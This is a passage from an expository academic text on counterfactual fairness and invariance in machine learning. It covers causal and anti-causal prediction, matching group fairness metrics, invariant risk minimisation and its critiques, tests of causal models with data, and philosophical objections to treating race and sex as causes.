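Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put that knowledge into a causal model. Let A now be any feature that should not matter, protected or not. Let X be the whole input, such as the text of a review, and let X(a) be the input as it would have been if an intervention had set A to a. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to A if

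f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

apart from cases with probability zero. When A is a protected attribute, Veitch and colleagues treat this as equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

Engineers often look for violations with a stress test, in which they edit an input and check whether the prediction changes. For example, they might replace Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, a romance actor, to see whether a film's genre affects the predicted rating. As with the name on Nadia's résumé, the edit only approximates the counterfactual.

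Nobody could list every aspect of a text that genre influences. The causal model instead divides the text by causal role, without saying which words belong where:

- X₀ is the part that A does not influence.
- The irrelevant part is influenced by A but has no causal link with the label Y.
- The mixed part is influenced by A and also has a causal link with Y.

A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on X₀. We can't pick out X₀ in a text, but we can use the causal graph to work out how it relates to A. An invariant predictor must relate to A in the same way, and we can check this with data.

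### Causal and anti-causal prediction

In causal prediction, the input causes the label. For example, Y might record whether shoppers marked a product review as helpful, and A might be the review's sentiment. Shoppers read the text and then vote. In anti-causal prediction, the label causes the input. For example, Y might be a reviewer's star rating of a film, and A might be the film's genre. The reviewer forms an opinion first and then writes the text to explain it.

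In both cases, A and Y may also be associated through confounding or selection. Confounding could arise if people who buy books write happier reviews and also click "helpful" more readily. Selection could arise if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only when they are excellent.

The condition for each structure follows from the rules for reading causal graphs. In causal prediction, the arrows run X₀ → Y ← mixed part ← A, and a confounder U may add A ← U → Y. Y is a collider on every path from A to X₀, so it blocks them all. X₀ is therefore independent of A, and so is any invariant prediction, which means the prediction satisfies demographic parity.

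Selection changes the result because choosing cases by A and Y holds an effect of Y fixed, which opens the collider. Holding Y itself fixed blocks the path through selection, so the prediction is independent of A given Y, which is equalized odds. But holding Y fixed would also open any path through a confounder or the mixed part, so the theorem assumes that there is no confounding and that the association is purely spurious, meaning that once A is known, only X₀ carries information about the label.

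In anti-causal prediction, the arrows run X₀ ← Y → mixed part ← A. Any association between A and X₀ passes through Y, which is not a collider here, so holding Y fixed removes that association. This gives equalized odds, whether the association between A and Y comes from confounding or selection.

| Structure | Condition on an invariant predictor | Group metric |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, no selection | f(X) independent of A | Demographic parity |
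| Causal, selection only, purely spurious | f(X) independent of A given Y | Equalized odds |
| Anti-causal | f(X) independent of A given Y | Equalized odds |

A predictor can meet the right condition without being invariant, because the condition concerns whole groups and changes in individual predictions can cancel out, as they did in the shortlist experiment. Anthis and Veitch later extended this link between causal structure and group metrics, and added a result on accuracy in unbiased data.

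The direction of causation between text and label can depend on where the labels came from. Eisenstein notes that the text is an effect of the label if the writer had the label in mind while writing, and a cause if an annotator assigned the label after reading. The same is true of résumés. If Y is the applicant's ability, it helped to produce the résumé, and an invariant score should satisfy equalized odds. If Y is a rating that a recruiter gave after reading the résumé, and there was no selection, the score should satisfy demographic parity. A firm that trained its software on recruiters' past ratings but treated them as measurements of ability would choose the wrong condition.

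### Training with a penalty

These conditions also offer a way to train a more invariant model without any counterfactual examples. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective:

prediction error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. The marginal penalty measures the distance between the distributions of predictions for A = 0 and A = 1, and it suits causal prediction without selection. The conditional penalty measures this distance separately for cases with Y = 0 and cases with Y = 1, then adds the two results, and it suits anti-causal prediction. The distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Training requires a record of A, or a proxy for it, for each example.

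The wrong penalty can push a good model towards using A. Suppose that 80% of the comedies in a dataset have good ratings, compared with 40% of the horror films, and that a model identifies the reviewer's opinion correctly 90% of the time for either genre. It will predict a good rating for 74% of the comedies and 42% of the horror films. The conditional penalty is zero, as it should be. The marginal penalty is positive because of the 32-point gap, which the model can close only by raising its predictions for horror films because of their genre or by ignoring some of what the reviewer wrote.

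In causal prediction, the conditional penalty can do similar damage. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed, whatever their sentiment, and shoppers find these proportions helpful:

| | Detailed | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 50% |
| Negative | 50% | 10% |

A model that bases its predictions only on how detailed a review is makes no use of sentiment. It would still incur the conditional penalty, because among the helpful reviews, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are detailed.

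Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, an early language model that they adapted to classify text. In one experiment, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon clothing reviews, so that the suffix was associated with the rating. Predicting the rating from the review is anti-causal because the rating shapes the review. They then swapped the suffixes and counted how often the predicted label changed. It changed in 1.4% of cases with the conditional penalty and, at best, 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also made the model much less accurate.

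The next experiments used unaltered reviews, with sentiment as A. The causal task, with 58,393 training examples, was to predict helpfulness votes. The anti-causal task, with 157,616, was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. For the stress test, a program replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. On both tasks, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to this change. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

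### Performance in a new population

Invariance is useful even if accuracy is the only goal. Veitch and colleagues consider new populations in which the causal graph and the overall distribution of Y stay the same but the confounding or selection changes. They prove that the most accurate invariant predictor in the training population is also the most accurate invariant predictor in every such population. In causal prediction, this result requires a purely spurious association and no mixture of confounding and selection. If there is confounding, its effect must also simply add to the effect of X₀.

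Experiments on the product reviews tested this. In the training data, sentiment and label agreed in 30% of cases, and the test sets varied that figure. Without a penalty, accuracy dropped sharply as agreement increased, and on the helpfulness task it was worse than chance when agreement reached 80%. Accuracy dropped less for models with the matching penalty, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

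A further test used pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset, where the task is to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Second sentences with words such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions, so a model can learn to look for those words. The task is anti-causal because the people who wrote the second sentences were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst, with little loss of overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair, which made it useless even though it perfectly satisfied the independence condition.

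An invariant predictor is not always the best choice. Suppose reviewers use the word "terrifying" only for good horror films. The word then reliably indicates a good film in any population, but an invariant predictor has to ignore it because genre influences it, which makes it part of the mixed part. If the association is purely spurious, the mixed part adds no useful information. If every genre also contains films with different ratings, the best invariant predictor has the smallest worst-case error across the possible populations.

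### Fairness and robustness in medical images

*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) applies this reasoning to a protected attribute, the patient's sex, in detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays. Pneumonia and sex both affect the image, and the paper assumes that the signs of pneumonia can be recovered from the image and do not depend on sex. The proportion of pneumonia patients who are women may vary between hospitals, from a minority to a majority. A model is risk invariant if its average error stays the same however that proportion changes.

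Equalized odds guarantees risk invariance. If a model misses 20% of pneumonia cases in each sex, it misses 20% overall, whatever the proportion of women. A model that misses 10% of cases in women and 50% in men misses 14% overall when women are 90% of the patients with pneumonia, and 46% when they are 10%. Makar and D'Amour also proved that the most accurate risk-invariant model satisfies equalized odds. That model violates demographic parity whenever pneumonia is more common in one sex.

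This changes the usual argument that fairness reduces accuracy. A model that can use sex will be more accurate in a population like the training data, but its advantage depends on a proportion that may differ at another hospital. The result also uses only rates that a hospital could measure, so nobody has to say what an X-ray would have looked like if the patient's sex had been different.

In the experiment, Makar and D'Amour selected 21,232 X-ray studies and skewed the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia cases were women and 90% of the healthy cases were men. They then varied this percentage from 10% to 95% in the test data. A standard neural network did best when the test data resembled the training data, and its performance fell quickly as the percentage moved away from 90%. Adding a penalty for violating demographic parity made the network rely on sex in the opposite direction,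 much as one would expect from the film example.

The conditional penalty should have worked, but it left some reliance on sex. It splits each batch of 64 images by diagnosis before comparing the sexes, so each comparison uses few images. Weighting the images so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, then comparing the sexes without splitting by diagnosis, worked better. With the proportions in this experiment, an image of a man with pneumonia would get a weight of 6.6 and an image of a woman with pneumonia a weight of 0.38. Very skewed data would make such weights unstable.

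The theorem does not cover every diagnosis. Heart conditions look very different in the electrocardiograms of children and adults, so a model that had to ignore age would lose information needed for the diagnosis. More recent work on how to interpret error rates for separate groups, such as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), cites the paper.

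### Invariance across environments

The penalties require someone to identify and record A. When nobody knows which features are spurious, researchers can instead compare data collected under different conditions, called environments, and keep the relationships that stay the same. This relies on autonomy, the assumption that an intervention elsewhere in the system leaves the equation for Y unchanged.

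Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with a cause C and an effect E of the outcome:

Y = C + noise with variance v

E = Y + noise with variance 1

C also has variance v, which differs between environments. A regression that predicts Y gives these coefficients:

| v | Using C alone | Using E alone | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.09 for C, 0.91 for E |
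| 20 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 for C, 0.95 for E |

Only the coefficient from the regression on C alone is the same in both rows. A regression on both variables relies mostly on E, because E is the better predictor in these environments. If someone then set E to a million, that regression's predictions would be absurd.

Invariant causal prediction turns this idea into a statistical test. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, describe the procedure:

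1. For every possible set of variables, test whether the regression of Y on that set has the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that appear in all of them.

If the test wrongly rejects the set of direct causes at most 5% of the time, then with at least 95% probability every reported variable is a direct cause. This is because the reported variables are those common to all passing sets, so whenever the set of direct causes passes, it must contain all of them.

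The guarantee requires that the environments leave the equation for Y unchanged, and the basic version also assumes no hidden confounders. The user doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, but if nothing differs, even the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes. This caution is a drawback in the example with C and E, where the method would reject C because the variance of the errors changes. The method also has to test about a million sets for 20 variables, and it needs variables that are plausible causes, which the pixels of an image are not.

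Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was an attempt to extend the idea to neural networks. It looks for a representation Φ of the input, a set of features that the network computes, such that one classifier w on top of it is the best possible in every environment at once. With Rᵉ for the average error in environment e, the objective is to

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) for every e

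This is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version. It multiplies the network's output by a number fixed at 1 and adds a penalty if slightly changing that number would reduce the error in any environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the images were given the wrong label, and every image was then coloured red or green. The colour matched the assigned label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

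| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The result attracted a lot of interest, but later theory showed that it depended heavily on the example. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data that mix stable features with features whose relation to the label varies. When the mixture is linear, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. If image backgrounds varied along 1,000 dimensions, for example, IRM would need at least 1,001 environments. For nonlinear mixtures, the paper constructs a predictor that almost perfectly satisfies the practical objective. But on data sufficiently different from the training data, it behaves like a predictor from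 ordinary training, and it gets nearly everything wrong if the correlations reverse.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a failure in a simplified version of the coloured digits, even with unlimited data. In their example, the shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere. The colour disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test. The table gives the squared-error loss, so lower is better:

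| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified version, which the practical penalty approximates, does worse in the test than ordinary training. It checks only whether scaling all predictions up or down would help, and a predictor that still uses colour can pass this check in both training environments. Kamath and colleagues also cite experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training, with current models and data augmentation, did as well as any method designed to work in new environments.

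*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends IRM to learning without labels, and other researchers have built invariance into the training of language models. Arjovsky and colleagues also suggested treating social groups as the environments. The best prediction for people with the same relevant features would then be the same in every group. This is a form of calibration, which generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. In the chest X-ray example, pneumonia was more common in one sex, so treating the sexes as environments would rule out the predictor that Makar and D'Amour recommend.

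## When ordinary data can test a counterfactual definition

Nobody can observe the score Nadia would have received as a man, but the firm's records can be used to compare the rates for men and women. Veitch and colleagues showed that an invariant predictor must satisfy a particular group metric, so failing the metric is evidence that a predictor is not invariant. Anthis and Veitch gave conditions under which invariance and the metric are equivalent, so that passing is also evidence that the predictor is invariant. An engineer could then draw the causal graph, find the matching metric, and use existing group fairness tools to check or enforce counterfactual fairness.

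### Three kinds of bias and their metrics

Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing in the model causes A or shares a cause with it. They also assume that the association between A and Y is purely spurious, so once A is known, only X₀, the part of the input that A does not influence, carries information about Y. Finally, they assume that the graph is faithful, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph blocks every path between them, and never because two effects cancel.

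A counterfactually fair predictor uses only X₀, so its group metric depends on the paths between X₀, A and Y. These paths differ with the source of the bias.

**Measurement error.** Software predicts whether defendants will commit another crime (Y*), but the data only show whether the authorities recorded one (Y). Race (A) affects the recording but not the crime. The path between X₀ and A is X₀ → Y* → Y ← A. Y is a collider and blocks this path, so X₀ is independent of A and demographic parity holds. Equalized odds fails because holding Y fixed opens the path. Calibration also fails because A affects Y directly.

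**Selection on the label.** Y is a disease, A is wealth, and the data include only people who had laboratory tests, which illness and wealth both make more likely. If S is entry into the data, the path is X₀ – Y → S ← A, where the arrow between X₀ and Y may point either way. Selection holds S fixed, which opens the path and breaks parity. The path runs through Y, so holding Y fixed as well blocks it again and gives equalized odds.

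**Selection on predictors.** Y is loan repayment, X₀ is a customer's finances, and both X₀ and A affect S, whether someone uses the bank. Holding S fixed opens the path Y ← X₀ → S ← A, so parity fails. Equalized odds also fails, because Y does not lie between X₀ and A. But every path from Y to A runs through X₀, so Y is independent of A given X₀, which gives calibration.

Some invented numbers show the pattern. In each case the fair predictor says yes when X₀ = 1.

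- Measurement error: half of each group has X₀ = 1. Of these people 60% reoffend, compared with 20% of the rest. The authorities record every reoffence in group 1 but only half of those in group 0.
- Selection on the label: each group has 100 sick and 100 healthy people, and X₀ = 1 for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. Everyone enters the data except 75 healthy people in group 0.
- Selection on predictors: 80 of 100 customers in group 0 have strong finances (X₀ = 1), compared with 50 of 100 in group 1. Of customers with strong finances 90% repay, compared with 50% of the others.

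| Rate in group 0 / group 1 | Measurement error | Selection on label | Selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted yes | **50% / 50%** | 68% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| Predicted yes, if Y = 1 | 75% / 75% | **80% / 80%** | 88% / 64% |
| Predicted yes, if Y = 0 | 44% / 33% | **20% / 20%** | 44% / 17% |
| Y = 1, if predicted yes | 30% / 60% | 94% / 80% | **90% / 90%** |

The general theorem covers any graph that meets the assumptions, and Anthis and Veitch extend it to seven related metrics. For example, an auditor concerned only with missed cases can apply the equalized odds rule to just the people with Y = 1.

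The calibration result needs a further condition, because the proof holds X₀ fixed while calibration holds the prediction fixed. A bank that approves everyone is counterfactually fair, but in the example 82% of borrowers in group 0 would repay and only 70% in group 1, so calibration fails. The result holds for a score that keeps all the information X₀ has about Y, such as the best fair estimate of the chance of repayment.

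### Accuracy in an unbiased population

As with the chest X-rays, how much fairness reduces accuracy depends on the population in which researchers measure accuracy. Anthis and Veitch prove that the fair predictor with the lowest error on the biased data has the lowest error of any predictor, fair or not, on a target population without the selection. Error here means a measure such as squared error, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are correct. The theorem covers selection on predictors, and also selection on the label if Y has the same overall distribution in both populations.

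A fair predictor can use only X₀, so the best one estimates P(Y | X₀) in the biased data. In the target population, the rest of the input adds no information about Y once X₀ is known, so the best predictor of any kind estimates P(Y | X₀) in that population. The remaining step of the proof is to show that these two probabilities are equal.

Selection on predictors depends only on X₀ and A, so it leaves the proportion with Y = 1 unchanged among people with the same X₀. Selection on the label leaves P(X₀ | Y) unchanged, but it can change P(Y | X₀), which by Bayes' rule also depends on how common Y is. In the laboratory example, 62% of the people in the data are sick, compared with half of the population. A positive prediction is right 86% of the time in the data but 80% in the population, so the theorem does not apply.

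It also does not cover measurement error, because the training data contain the recorded label rather than the true one. In the example with two groups of equal size, the best fair predictor would put the risk for people with X₀ = 1 at 45%, although 60% of them reoffend. A court that used a 50% cut-off would therefore class nobody as high-risk.

The theorem also presupposes a definite target population, which a bank can name more easily than the developer of a general-purpose language model can.

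### Averaging over the attribute

Anthis and Veitch also give a simple way to build a fair predictor:

1. Train an ordinary predictor on both X and A, so that it estimates P(Y = 1 | X, A).
2. For each person, compute the prediction with A = 0 and again with A = 1, leaving X alone.
3. Average the two, weighted by each group's share of the population.

f_fair(X) = P(A = 0) × f(X, 0) + P(A = 1) × f(X, 1)

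The average no longer depends on the person's recorded A, but X might still carry A's influence. The purely spurious assumption rules this out. If only X₀ is informative once A is known, then

P(Y = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X₀, A)

Both terms of the average therefore depend on X₀ alone, and changing A does not change X₀. Leaving A out of training would not achieve this.

The hiring example violates the assumption, because sex affects experience and experience affects the score. If we treat the score as the trained predictor and average it over the two sexes with equal weight, Nadia gets 72, halfway between 70 and 74. As a man with nine years of experience, she would get 82. Averaging removes the four-point bonus for men but leaves the ten-point difference that comes through experience.

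### The Adult income experiment

Anthis and Veitch tested the method on Adult, a US census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They simulated the protected attribute, A, by assigning each person 0 or 1 with a coin toss. For each person with A = 1, they changed the recorded race to "Other" with a probability of 80%. They used the resulting data as the target population, then made three biased versions of it, one for each graph, and trained predictors on each version.

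| Bias | Ordinary, biased data | Fair, biased data | Ordinary, target | Fair, target | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

Under selection on the label, the fair predictor lost 1.6 percentage points of accuracy on the biased data and gained 1.0 on the target, where it did as well as a predictor trained on the target. Under selection on predictors, fairness made no difference to accuracy. Under measurement error, the fair predictor lost 5.9 points on the biased data and gained 1.7 on the target, but it stayed 4.7 points behind the predictor trained on correct labels. Averaging removed the dependence on A but did not restore the labels that the error had changed.

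The fair predictor's group differences also followed the theory:

| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | **−0.05 points** | 9.1 points | −81.6 points |
| Selection on label | 13.2 points | **−0.2 points** | 22.3 points |
| Selection on predictors | 14.3 points | 7.9 points | **0.4 points** |

This confirms that the method works on data built to fit the assumptions. It doesn't show how often real data fit them, since nothing earlier influenced the coin toss and the toss affected only one column. The experiment also started from a fair predictor and checked its metrics, whereas an auditor usually has to infer fairness from a satisfied metric, and that inference depends on faithfulness.

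### A predictor that passes the test and changes for everyone

Let A and U be independent fair coins, and let X = U xor A, so X is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The prediction is X.

| | Prediction if A = 0 | Prediction if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People with U = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| People with U = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of each group gets a prediction of 1, so demographic parity holds exactly, but changing A reverses the prediction for every person. The graph has an arrow from A to X, so under faithfulness A and X would be associated. They are independent only because A's effect on X among people with U = 0 cancels its effect among people with U = 1.

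The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is improbable. If 60% of people had U = 1, the prediction would be 1 for 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and parity would fail. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, cite a proof that, for some common families of models, the parameter values that produce such cancellations have measure zero, like single points on a line. But they add that some effects exist to balance others, as in biological systems or policy decisions.

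Enforcing a group metric is such a decision, because training with a parity penalty adjusts the predictor until the difference between groups disappears, whether or not the effects on individuals do. Faithfulness is therefore a more plausible assumption for a predictor that wasn't designed to pass the test. Effects that nearly cancel are also hard to detect in practice. If 51% of people had U = 1, the groups' rates would be 51% and 49%. An audit of 1,000 people per group would probably miss that gap, even though every individual's prediction would still depend on A.

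In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independences bounds the share of people whose prediction would change if their group changed. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, each person belongs to one of four types: always yes, always no, yes only in group 0, or yes only in group 1. If half of each group gets a yes, the last two types must be equally common, but together they could make up any share of the population, from nobody to everybody.

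The rates themselves sometimes limit how many people the attribute can affect. If only 20% of each group gets a yes, at most 20% of people would get a yes only in group 0, and at most 20% only in group 1. Parity at this rate therefore guarantees that the attribute makes no difference to at least 60% of people.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among discrete models that satisfy the required independences, the invariant ones have measure zero. This does not conflict with the argument for faithfulness, which starts from all models in which A affects the prediction and finds that independence is rare among them. Neither result gives the probability that a particular system is fair, because engineers do not pick models at random. For example, an engineer who uses only inputs that A does not influence gets invariance by construction.

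In almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor that doesn't receive A itself is counterfactually invariant only if it depends solely on inputs that A doesn't influence. So if A influences every input, only a constant predictor is counterfactually invariant in almost all of these models.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly the same, although researchers have celebrated the first and dismissed the second as simple and flawed.

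Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute A. A counterfactually fair prediction depends on those factors in the same way whatever the value of A. Since independence means the factors have the same distribution in every group, the predictions do too.

In the argument from parity to counterfactual fairness, the output of any predictor that satisfies parity serves as the person's background factor. Parity makes this factor independent of A. The new predictor returns the factor unchanged, so an intervention on A cannot affect the prediction.

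In the coin example, this construction treats X itself as a background factor. In the resulting causal model, A has no effect on X, so the prediction is fair. But in the model that generated the data, A reverses X for everyone. Both models produce the same data, two independent fair coins.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that this treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Silva, one of the authors of "Counterfactual Fairness", gives a counterexample that looks more like an ordinary test score. Suppose X follows a normal distribution in each group, and the predictor reports how many standard deviations a person is above or below their own group's average:

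Ŷ = (X − mean of own group) / (standard deviation of own group)

This satisfies parity, since the scores have the same distribution in each group. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's value of X in one group and the value they would have had in the other. If ρ = 1, a woman with a score of 2 would also score 2 as a man. If ρ = 0.5, her score as a man would average 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. No dataset contains both values for the same person, so even a perfect experiment on A could not measure ρ.

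Rosenblatt and Witter recommend a nearly identical predictor for use as a simple benchmark. On the law school data, its error was slightly lower than that of Kusner and colleagues' hidden-knowledge predictor (0.919 versus 0.936). It also keeps the order of people within each group, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider important for trust. These advantages do not determine the value of ρ.

Much of the dispute is about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter say openly that they start with a predictor and may then build any model that suits it. Silva, like Kusner and colleagues, treats the model as a claim about the world and requires the predictor to be fair under that claim. A regulator who wants to know whether a real applicant would have received a different answer needs the second approach.

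Under a strong enough causal assumption, parity would imply counterfactual fairness. If X = A + ε, with the same ε for a person whichever group they belong to, then ρ is 1. A linear predictor built from X and A that satisfies parity must depend only on X − A, which is ε, so it is counterfactually fair. Silva points out that no experiment can distinguish this equation from one in which ε also changes with A.

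Counterfactual fairness does not always imply parity either. In the hiring example, recruitment through the veterans' network linked U₁ to sex, so even a counterfactually fair score differed between the groups. Definitions that permit some causal paths also allow differences between groups.

### Using data to reject a causal model

When an assumed model implies parity, a failure of parity refutes the model. Kusner and colleagues prove that parity follows if the record determines the background factors exactly and those factors are independent of A. Rosenblatt and Witter tested for parity on the law school data. The error-term predictor was counterfactually fair under its own model, but the distribution of its output differed clearly between groups defined by race and sex (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). The error terms therefore still carried information about race or sex, contrary to the model. The hidden-knowledge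 predictor passed the same test, so its model was not refuted, though passing does not confirm it.

Fawkes and colleagues show how selection into a dataset can rule out a whole class of causal models. Many causal analyses assume that the background factors are independent and that nothing in the model causes sex. This implies that the men in a dataset, had they been born female, would on average look like the women. A randomized trial justifies such a comparison, but a pool of law school applicants may not, because some of the men might not have applied if they had been born female.

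The assumption fails in the Adult data. Women entered the dataset at 0.475 times the rate of men, but its rules admitted every woman in the census sample who worked and earned more than a minimum amount. For the assumption to hold, these women would have to be about 2.1 times as likely to enter the data if they were men, which is impossible because their probability of entering was already 1. Sex in Adult therefore does not fit the class of models that most methods assume, including those used in two published experiments on path-specific fairness. Anthis and Veitch avoided the problem by using a simulated attribute.

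In Berkeley's admissions data, the gap between men and women disappeared within departments. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) examines what this implies about discrimination. If nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and admission, auditors can test whether sex and admission are independent within departments. Rejecting independence would establish a direct effect of sex. Failing to reject it leaves the question "undecidable", because a model with the same structure as the coin example could hide the effect.

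But technical skill could easily affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Bhadane and colleagues allow for this by using Judea Pearl's 1995 test. Suppose 70% of the men apply to a department and get in, while 60% of the women apply to it and get rejected. If sex had no direct effect, the department would make the same decision about each person as a man or as a woman. It would then admit at least 70% of people if they applied and reject at least 60%, which is impossible. A total above 100% therefore proves a direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues prove that the test covers definitions based on graphs, interventions and counterfactuals, because these can't be told apart using the data in this setting.

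The six largest departments passed, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the admissions is undecidable. But the departments would have passed whatever their decisions, even if they had admitted every man and rejected every woman. The total can exceed 100% only if a department's share of the male applicants and its share of the female applicants add up to more than 100%, and none of the six had even a third of the applicants of either sex.

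Other recent tests quantify uncertainty but still rely on a causal model or compare only groups. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) compares the treatment of people similar to a complainant with that of people similar to the complainant's counterfactual version. It gives a confidence interval for the difference, but the analyst must first assume a causal model to generate the counterfactual version, and the interval does not account for errors in that model.

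Fu, Ding and colleagues (*Testing for Causal Fairness*, 2025) change the protected attribute, A, in a system's input and test whether the distribution of its outputs moves by more than a chosen tolerance. Without the tolerance, a test with enough data would flag even a trivial difference. But software that received U and A and returned U xor A would pass with a distance of zero, even though changing A changes every person's answer. Someone who could run the software twice for each person, once with each value of A, would see this by comparing the two answers.

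## Arguments that the definitions are unclear, harmful or out of reach

Counterfactual fairness depends on what score Nadia would have received if she had been a man, and some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that this question has a definite meaning. Other critics accept that it does but argue that rules based on it harm the people they should protect, or that no general-purpose language model could satisfy such rules.

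### Race and sex as causes

The first objection came from statisticians, who doubted that race can be a cause. In the framework that Donald Rubin and Paul Holland developed, a cause is something that could either happen or not happen to the same person, such as taking a drug. Their slogan was "no causation without manipulation". Nobody can assign a race to an adult, so on this view race does not cause anything that happens to that adult. Even if race is treated as a cause that acts from birth, schooling, speech and income all come after it, so a researcher who holds them fixed removes part of its effect.

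Others, including Judea Pearl and the economist James Heckman, reply that this is only a practical obstacle, because we can define what would follow from a change even if nobody can make it. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that reply but objects for a different reason. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, walks around New York in white make-up. A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the effect of race can't be isolated in the way the sketch appears to isolate it.

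The argument rests on a constructivist view of race, which holds that slavery, segregation and unequal access to housing and work created racial categories and gave skin colour its social meaning. On this view, race is the whole system of relations and meanings, and skin colour is only a sign of it. Changing the sign while keeping everything else about a person the same therefore does not change their race. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to measuring the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay while holding history, institutions, language and culture fixed. Holding these fixed removes most of what makes the two countries different.

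In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply the same objection to causal graphs. These graphs assume that an intervention on one equation leaves the others unchanged, a property called autonomy or, in their paper, modularity. This assumption makes sense when cause and effect exist independently, like a thrown rock and a broken window. But some features are constitutive, meaning that they make a thing what it is. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Removing one of the hydrogen atoms leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

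Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Under modularity, we could intervene so that all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, but argue that the category would change if its central practices did.

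They make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions data. To find the direct effect of sex, an analyst holds the choice of department fixed. But they argue that more men than women applying to study mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. If equal numbers applied, sex would have a different social meaning, so how admissions staff would behave in that world may not tell us whether they discriminate in ours.

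They use another example to show why they think the social meaning matters morally. An admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If teachers also steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to resemble sex discrimination. So the effects labeled "indirect" in a causal graph help to explain why the direct effect is wrong.

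Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow someone to vary it in a model. They consider three:

- If race is a biological trait, we can imagine changing it, but scientists and philosophers have extensively criticised this theory.
- If races do not exist, there is nothing to change.
- If race is a social construction, it has no clear meaning apart from the history and power relations that produced it.

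They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the biological theory, which they consider outdated and potentially harmful.

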